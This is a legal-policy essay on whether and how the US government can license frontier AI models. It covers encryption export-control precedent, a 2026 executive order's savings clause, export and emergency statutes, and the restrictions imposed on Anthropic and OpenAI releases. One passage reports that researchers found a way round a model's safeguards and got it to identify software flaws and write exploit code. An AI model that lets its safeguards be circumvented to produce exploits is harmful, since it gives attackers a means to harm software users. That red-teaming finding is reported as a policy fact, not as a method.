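| 1996 to 2000 | Commerce Department licence, with easier terms for weaker products | Commerce Department licence |
| 2000 to 2010 | One-time review; export allowed after 30 days of silence | Notice by e-mail |
| 2010 to 2021 | Notice and yearly report; review for sensitive products | Notice by e-mail |
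| Since 2021 | Yearly report, with many mass-market products exempt; review for sensitive products | Nothing, unless the cryptography is non-standard |

US regulations still require a licence for encryption exports to any country except Canada, but most products now go abroad under the exception, without a licence application.

### Would the courts treat model weights as speech?

The encryption cases leave the status of AI models uncertain. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans combine artistic choices with instructions for lift shafts and foundations. Training algorithms resemble Bernstein's source code because people write and discuss them. But nobody discusses a model's weights number by number, and they are instructions to a machine, so they are more like object code.

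They also read the Ninth Circuit as refusing to protect object code. This overstates the ruling, because the judges expressed no opinion on object code, which Snuffle didn't involve. Precedent therefore supports the argument about weights less than it seems to. Researchers also publish weights so that other scientists can study and alter them, and a court might see such an academic release as part of a scholarly exchange.

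A licensing law could be constitutional even if weights are speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit system doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards if it applies regardless of what people want to say. A limit based on computing power would probably meet that condition. A test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen might not, since officials would be judging the model's words. The law would then face the strictest constitutional standard, which requires it to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

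Mark and Scher think it could pass. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. That precedent fits well if a model helps terrorists make biological weapons, but less well if the concern is loss of control over a model, because judges may find that danger too speculative.

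### The 2025 rule on model weights

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on AI model weights. The framework was mainly meant to control advanced chips, but it also added closed weights to the control list if training the model took at least 10^26 operations. BIS feared that such models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance.

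Exporters of these weights needed a licence for any destination, and BIS would presume that it should refuse each application (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The rule also applied to some weights produced abroad with chips based on American technology. But a broad exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless they were exporting to a country under an arms embargo. An American developer could still have run its model in a data centre in Brazil if it met BIS's security conditions.

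The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted all open weights. According to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The exemptions followed the reasoning BIS had used for encryption in 2011, that controlling something anyone can download achieves nothing. But a developer could apparently escape the rule by publishing its weights. The rule was designed to stop private transfers of weights to adversaries, and it gave officials no say over public releases.

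BIS could close that gap by keeping published weights under export control, as it once did with encryption code and still does with some files for making guns. It would then need to require permission before publication, as it did in the rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. But an agency cannot repeal a regulation with a press release, and BIS told Congress's auditors that it had only begun the repeal process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The auditors concluded in May 2026 that the decision not to enforce the rule was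 itself a rule, which BIS should have sent to Congress. BIS still had not formally repealed the 2025 rule when the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) went to press in mid-2026.

The United States therefore had a licensing system for the weights of frontier models but did not enforce it. A later administration could presumably enforce the old text again, though it would have to give companies fair warning.

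### Why encryption was easier to set free

Two features of encryption made relaxing its controls much safer than relaxing controls on frontier models would be, so this history does not show that AI controls will also relax once officials get used to the technology.

The first is that encryption is mainly defensive. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it also protects bank accounts, medical records and the government's own networks, so restricting it left many innocent people less secure. Some of that harm outlasted the controls. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed. A frontier model can also defend networks, but it might find the flaws an attacker needs or help someone make a pathogen, and victims can't undo that harm by having a copy of the model.

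The second is that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. An American licence requirement kept very few people from encrypting their messages. A licence requirement has more effect on a closed frontier model that only one or two companies can produce, at least until someone else catches up or publishes comparable weights. After that, the case for controlling exports of the older model becomes about as weak as it was for encryption.

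When BIS relaxed the rules for ordinary encryption products in 2010, it still required a licence to sell governments outside a group of close allies tools that can attack or disrupt computer networks. It also kept the 30-day review for certain tools that analyse vulnerabilities or investigate break-ins. An AI model that can find and exploit software flaws has more in common with those tools than with a program that encrypts e-mail.

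## What the savings clause in the June 2026 executive order does

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up the voluntary testing framework for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. It also contains a savings clause, 3(c), which disclaims any compulsory licensing of AI models. A savings clause states what an order does not do or which existing powers it leaves alone. The text of 3(c) is much narrower than a ban on licensing, which is how lawyers and officials have often described it.

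### The voluntary framework in section 3

The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the framework. The Congressional Research Service calculates the deadline as 1 August. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks.

The departments' first job was to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. A model that reaches a threshold on it becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold depends on what a model can do, it avoids a weakness of President Biden's reporting duty, which relied on computing power. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework.

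The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The sentence in the Federal Register refers only to setting the threshold, but lawyers generally assume that the director also decides which models meet it. Developers can't easily check whether their models meet the threshold because the benchmark is secret, though officials may share their assessments "as appropriate".

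A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials up to 30 days' access before "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer and officials choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't specify what officials should look for during the 30 days or do if they find a serious problem. It also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) warns that a model might stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely. That could happen, but section 3 gives officials no power to keep it there if the developer disagrees.

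Under the five-question test, the framework is voluntary testing combined with consultation. If officials haven't finished after 30 days, the developer can release the model, as it could have without showing it to them. The order sets no penalty for developers that don't participate.

### The May draft was voluntary too

President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had called the president that morning. He reportedly relayed an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing in practice.

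The framework in that draft was voluntary, though reports conflict on this. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text, in which agencies would "design a voluntary framework" and developers could give the government access for up to 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) found the same wording in the copy that Politico published. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* instead reports that the final order replaced "90-day mandatory testing" with a voluntary 30 days.

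Other accounts agree. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the draft would have "asked" developers to share their models. Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported on 8 May that the planned order would not require government approval of models. Officials may have considered stricter terms at another stage, but the draft that President Trump refused to sign did not make the 90 days compulsory.

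Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats clause 3(c) as an addition to the June version, but the May draft already contained it, word for word. The drafters evidently expected people to accuse them of indirectly creating a licence, and used the clause to answer in advance. It didn't satisfy the objectors, who seem to have worried less about the order's legal effect than about what it might lead to.

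The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the May draft and the June order. The order shortened the period from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. The shorter period makes taking part less burdensome for developers but gives evaluators less time. It also reduces the risk of a queue. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, had pointed out that developers recently released six models within three months. Under the May draft, officials might have had to examine all six at once.

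### Clause 3(c), phrase by phrase

The clause is a single sentence, and almost every phrase narrows it.

| Phrase | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing in this section" | Section 3 | Statutes, other orders and the rest of this one |
| "construed to authorize" | Permission that someone might claim to find in section 3 | Permission from any other source |
| "the creation of" | New requirements | Arguably, the enforcement of licence requirements that already exist |
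| "mandatory governmental" | Requirements that the government imposes | Voluntary arrangements and conditions set by private companies |
| "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" | Rules that make a developer get permission | Duties to report or to undergo tests, and arguably a review that ends in release unless officials object |
| "development, publication, release, or distribution" | Training, open weights and other forms of release | Arguably, a developer's internal use of a finished model |
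| "new AI models, including frontier models" | New models of any size | Arguably, models already on the market |

The first two phrases of the savings clause matter most. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) applies the clause to the whole order, although the clause covers only section 3. This makes little practical difference, because no other section creates a licensing power either.

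The order's savings clause does not authorize compulsory licensing, but it does not prohibit it either. Another law could still authorize it, just as a hotel guest whose room key doesn't cover the gym can still go in after paying for the gym separately. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) misreads "authorize" when it tells clients that the order "explicitly prohibits" compulsory licensing.

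### Could an agency still require a licence?

The case that it could rests on four premises:

1. Clause 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises.
2. Declining to authorise a licence does not forbid one.
3. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have.
4. Some existing statute lets an agency require permission to release a model.

If all four conditions are true, that agency could still require a licence. The first is clear from the words "this section". The third is equally clear, because under section 5(a) nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law" to an agency.

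The second premise fits the ordinary meaning of "authorize", but it makes the clause look pointless, because the clause would disclaim a power that the order could never have conferred. An order needs a legal basis to impose duties on companies, and this one cites no statute that could support compulsory licensing. Courts usually try to give every provision some effect, so a judge might look for a stronger meaning.

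The clause does have a modest legal use. Congress has given many national security powers to the president, who can delegate them to agencies by executive order. Clause 3(c) stops an agency from claiming that section 3 delegated one of these powers to it. The clause was also meant to reassure the industry, and drafters often include reassurance that has no legal effect.

That leaves the fourth premise, which depends on the statutes because the order can't create such a power itself.

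A developer challenging a licence requirement would need to show that officials had exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Showing that they had broken the promise in section 3(c) wouldn't be enough, because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable rights.

### How courts treat savings clauses

Two appeals court decisions show how judges approach such clauses. In February 2001, President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies neither to require nor to forbid union agreements on construction projects they funded. Unions sued, and in *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order, which applied only "to the extent permitted by law". The court reasoned that an agency had to follow the order where it lawfully could, and that where a statute prohibited this, the order itself required the agency to obey the statute.

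*Allbaugh* supports taking section 5 of the 2026 order at face value, since section 5 contains a similar instruction to act consistently with the law. The case also supports the second premise. President Bush's order forbade agencies to impose a requirement, and the court accepted that he could do this as head of the executive branch. President Trump could have told agencies not to require licences for AI models wherever the law left them a choice, but clause 3(c) contains no such instruction.

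The Ninth Circuit gave a savings clause less weight in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018). In 2017, President Trump had ordered officials to cut off federal grants to "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The government argued that the order was harmless because it applied only where consistent with law. The court held, by two votes to one, that this general phrase could not override a clear and specific command. It found the command unlawful because Congress, which controls federal spending, had not authorised it.

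An agency can obey both section 3(c) and section 5 by claiming no licensing power under section 3 and using whatever power it had before the order. Because the two provisions don't conflict, a developer could not rely on this case to argue that the specific words of 3(c) should prevail over the general words of section 5.

The San Francisco decision would be more useful to a developer if officials used the framework itself to force developers to wait for permission. The government might then cite the word "voluntary" and clause 3(c) as proof that it had done nothing unlawful. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit could look past the disclaimer and consider what officials had actually done.

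### The clause as a promise about policy

Those who read 3(c) as a ban can fairly reply that executive orders matter beyond their legal effect. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that an order can also publicly announce the executive branch's policy goals. Officials who want to keep their jobs pay attention to what the president wants, even if a court wouldn't enforce it.

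The White House encouraged this interpretation. Sacks wrote on the day of signing that the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes the White House as denying that it was conducting oversight of AI models, which it called "government overreach" that would chill speech and innovation. An official who later proposed a general licensing system would have had to explain why the president had changed his mind.

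This account explains the clause's political meaning well, but the clause is not a legal prohibition, and the promise lasts only as long as the president wants to keep it. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) treats this sequence as a failure of the voluntary approach.

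Sacks's wording also allows for such a step, since he referred to a "new" regime and export licensing is long established.

### The Defense Production Act

LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) concludes that existing statutes could not support a comprehensive system of AI oversight, though several could support parts of one.

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to impose his reporting duty, is best suited to notification. Section 705 lets the president demand information and inspect companies' premises and property. An ambitious administration might argue that testing a model counts as inspecting property. But the power exists to help the government administer the Act, which concerns industry's capacity to meet the needs of national defence. The further a demand strays from that purpose, the weaker its legal basis. Most of the Act's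 powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

Section 705 doesn't let officials stop a release after they have read a report. Another part of the Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate scarce goods. The government could perhaps use that part to get early access to a model. It would be a poor basis for licensing, because the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before using it to control the material's general distribution in the civilian market. Scarcity would be hard to show for a model, because its developer can copy it at will.

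### Export law and hosted models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a stronger basis for licensing because export control already works through licences. Under the U.S. Code, the president must "regulate the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items". The Act defines an "in-country transfer" as a change of user or use within a foreign country, so it doesn't let officials require a licence when an American company releases a model only to American citizens.

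How much of a wider release the Act covers depends on what crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026) finds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights fit the Act best, because they are the technology itself. A developer that published its weights for anyone to download would be sending them abroad, although the exemption for published material complicates this. But a developer that hosts a model on its own servers never sends the weights to customers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.

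Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could be exports. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack tool. Officials would have a reasonable argument for controlling those answers. They would find it harder to justify cutting off every foreigner who uses the model for ordinary tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet, unless they could show that the developer's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

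The weakest theory is that access to a model is itself an export. Someone in Toronto who types a question into a chatbot receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and under its rules merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it, as the Harvard Law Review points out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered such use.

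A company would struggle to bring these objections to court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that let courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. The exemption also lets BIS act without asking for public comments. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution, including its protection of speech, or that they plainly exceeded their powers. But claims that officials exceeded their powers rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass". Export law is therefore attractive to officials even where their reading of it is doubtful.

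### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) also mentions licences. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then, by "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

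These conditions make the Act a poor basis for general licensing. If an American company releases an American model to customers at home, the transaction may involve no foreign interest, and the threat may come from the model itself. The Act is better suited to keeping out a model from a hostile country.

Even then, an exception known as the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020, two federal judges relied on this exception to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. The government would probably reply that it was restricting a tool for cyberattacks, and a court would have to decide.

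Clause 3(c) also matters more under the emergency statute than under export law. The Commerce Secretary already has authority to run the export licensing system, but an agency using the emergency statute would need a declared emergency and a delegation of power from the president. The clause makes clear that section 3 doesn't delegate that power. An earlier emergency order on foreign threats to information technology might help, but it was designed to target imports.

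### What the tariff ruling means for AI

The Supreme Court considered the emergency statute in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on almost all imports. The court held, six to three, that the power to regulate did not include a power to tax.

Of the six justices in the majority, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress. They wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies, and they thought it telling that no president had used the statute for tariffs in half a century. The other three, led by Justice Kagan, reached the same result through ordinary interpretation of the text. In *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine*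 (2026), Venable expects the decision to influence how lower courts treat other claims of executive power.

Opponents of AI licensing can make good use of this doctrine. The power to license every frontier model release would have enormous economic importance, and no president has found it in these statutes before. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the June restrictions, invoked the doctrine for this reason.

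But the ruling is less of an obstacle to licensing exports than it first appears. In the emergency statute, Congress mentioned licences and the power to prohibit transactions, but not tariffs. The three justices who applied the doctrine also relied heavily on Congress's exclusive constitutional power to tax. They left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs, for which the principal dissent would have made an exception. It isn't clear that a majority would apply the doctrine to a licence for sending model weights to China.

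Officials who want to stretch an old statute must also contend with the end of judicial deference to agencies. BIS can no longer win merely by showing that "export" could reasonably cover chatbot access. Courts may still give weight to an agency's long-standing view, but BIS's earlier treatment of cloud computing favours the developers. The Supreme Court based its 2024 ruling against deference on the Administrative Procedure Act, and export decisions are exempt from the relevant part of that law, so officials could argue that the old deference still applies to those decisions. Judges who believe that interpreting statutes is their job may not be receptive.

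| Instrument | Best existing legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Defense Production Act | Demands must serve the Act's purposes, and Congress must renew the power |
| Voluntary testing and consultation | No power to compel is needed | Developers can refuse |
| Review | Export law, with a waiting period like the one BIS used for encryption | Covers exports and foreign recipients, not purely domestic release |
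| Preclearance and licensing | Export law for weights; emergency powers for some transactions with a foreign interest | No clear power over release to Americans |

The fourth premise is therefore true for some exports and probably false for purely domestic releases. But frontier models are rarely released only to Americans. If officials require a licence for foreign users and the developer can't reliably tell which users are foreign, it may have to cut off everyone until it gets the licence.

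## When a voluntary scheme works like a licence

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that would use it to defend computer systems. Three days later nobody could use either version, because the Commerce Department had required a licence for foreign access to both.

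### Eighteen days of export controls

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

This was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching certain countries' military intelligence services. The regulation names countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick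 applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew the letter, and violating it could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

Lutnick did not explain the danger in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the method and got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

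Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the letter took away an ability that customers could still get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could not compare it with the government's evidence because that evidence was secret.

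Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that CAISI was the body that made such assessments, S&P Global reported. He added that such letters, unlike ordinary licence decisions, don't need sign-off from other departments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness, but they leave it unclear what CAISI had concluded by 12 June.

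Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for that kind of detail in a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

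Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside evaluators, computing power for research, and prompt warnings about serious new ways round its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls. But a regulator could have written very similar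 terms into a licence, and Anthropic published the promises on the day it got its permission back.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners approved by the government. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

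OpenAI complied on 26 June. About 20 companies got access, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them all. OpenAI described this more softly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, writing that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent officials names and got feedback on them. None of these accounts mentions a disputed name, so it is impossible to tell whether officials could veto a company or were only consulted.

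CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would launch publicly two days later. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the launch a "green light". A White House official objected to the phrase and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Government testing may therefore have made the model safer, as it did for ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but the public cannot check because Altman did not name any of the changes.

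### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in the software behind critical infrastructure. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to section 2(d) of the June order and describes industry's role as voluntary. Gold Eagle doesn't control releases, but joining it was among the promises Anthropic announced when the export controls ended, which shows how voluntary schemes can become linked to compulsory ones.

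The White House finished its testing framework by the August deadline but decided not to publish it. The order makes the benchmark for cyber capabilities secret but doesn't classify the framework. An official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final text with invited companies on 4 August but didn't let them scan or photograph it. A month later those companies were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

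Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed at those meetings, who described its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days of government access, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to change it.

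The framework leaves out open models and includes a disclaimer that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This is a large gap for catastrophic risk, since nobody can recall published weights. The framework also does not cover the strongest Chinese open models. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

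OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). One would expect the framework to cover this model if it covers any, but outsiders can't check because the government's threshold is secret.

There were more promises in the autumn but no public rules. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether developers may share models with foreign governments. The Joint Commitment of 29 September, whose timetable was agreed on 3 December, added company-hired auditors but did not make government testing compulsory. Duball reported that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

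### Applying the five questions

The three episodes have different legal forms.

| Question | June letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for foreign access | No | No |
| Does the government get information before release? | Anthropic had already let officials test Fable's safeguards | Yes, for about a month | Yes, for up to 30 days |
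| Does the government assess it? | Yes, but the assessment is secret | Yes, by CAISI | Yes, by officials from several agencies |
| What if the government says nothing? | Foreign access stays unlawful | Release is lawful, but OpenAI waited | Release is lawful |
| Can there be conditions or withdrawal? | Yes, both | Only terms that OpenAI accepted | Only terms that the developer accepts |

The June letter was licensing in the full legal sense, though only for foreigners. The other two were voluntary testing combined with consultation, so OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone in June, and a developer today can lawfully ignore the framework.

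It is much harder to say whether the government would punish a refusal. The clearest evidence comes from the July hearing, where Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the June order. A company's lawyers would read that as a warning. But Kessler spoke after GPT-5.6 had launched, so his answer doesn't show what officials had told OpenAI in June.

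There is also no known case of a developer suffering for a refusal. Anthropic, the most obvious candidate, says it worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards. The letter was therefore not a punishment for refusing, unless officials had privately asked Anthropic to delay, which is one of the things the four House members wanted to know. That may be even worse for developers, because it means a company can cooperate with the testers and still lose its product three days after release.

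A developer that hears nothing from the agency is still formally free to launch. After what happened in June, though, it would probably rather wait for some sign of approval, because an order that arrives after launch disrupts customers who already depend on the model. If developers generally do wait, a busy or undecided agency can delay a release without making any decision, as it can under preclearance.

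### The argument that this is licensing

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, made an early version of this argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The essay calls the June order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody knows what a company must do to get permission. It adds that even the administration doesn't seem to know which safeguards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

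Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which are the main things a licensing agency decides. The export controls on Anthropic serve as the penalty, because every other developer saw what happened.

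Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let a president restrict a model temporarily. He objects to that power being unlimited and secret. He also points to the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to designate a "supply chain risk". Just Security noted in June that this dispute had led to speculation that officials were singling the company out. Nobody has shown that they were, but published criteria would make the suspicion easier to test.

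The argument is convincing for June and early July, when one company had lost its product and another was sending officials the names of its customers. It is weaker for the period since August, because almost nothing is known about how officials have used the framework. If they have let several developers launch on schedule without demanding changes, the arrangement works more like voluntary testing than licensing. Evidence of such launches would help the administration, which is one reason its decision to keep everything secret is odd.

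### A request is still a request

The White House official who disputed the "green light" told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and that all testing and meetings are voluntary. OpenAI said it chose to do a preview because that was the best route to a wide release. Altman called the testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

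A stronger defence than the one the official gave is that a request is not necessarily coercive just because the government holds a power in reserve. Governments often make such requests. The FDA does so whenever it consults a developer about a genetically modified crop. If BIS may lawfully require a licence for a model, then warning the developer first gives it the added choice of cooperating or making BIS use the formal power and defend doing so. Anthropic would surely have preferred a request on 8 June to an order on 12 June.

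This defence applies only as far as the government's reserve power extends. Export law may let BIS restrict foreigners' access to a model, but it gives officials no clear authority over a release to Americans. Yet the White House asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from nearly all American customers. Officials could answer that OpenAI was no better able than Anthropic to tell foreign users from American ones, so a formal licence requirement would have had much the same effect. That is probably true, but accepting this argument would make the legal limit on export controls meaningless for any online product.

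The lawyer Lars Noah calls this practice arm-twisting. In *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997), he defined it as an agency threatening a sanction, or the loss of a benefit, to get "voluntary" compliance with something it could not impose directly. Noah worried that companies rarely challenge the agency because they will need its goodwill again, so courts seldom decide where its power ends.

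Tim Wu defended some of these threats in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that informal pressure can be the best tool when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, because a formal rule written too early may lock in a mistake. Formal rules make more sense once the industry has settled and regulators understand the problem. Wu's argument fits June 2026 quite well, when officials were dealing with a new kind of cyber capability and had no finished framework, but it fits less well each month. It also doesn't justify keeping the demands secret, because other companies learn very little from a private threat and so have less chance to adjust.

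### What courts have said about informal pressure

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban anything. The commission sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers later visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. It was legally free to ignore the notices, but the Supreme Court observed that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" and held that the scheme was an unconstitutional system of censorship.

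The court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurers that sold policies endorsed by the gun-rights group. The group alleged that she had offered to overlook one insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun organisations. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not use threats to suppress speech they dislike. The ruling applied even though Vullo had authority over insurers and some of the policies were unlawful.

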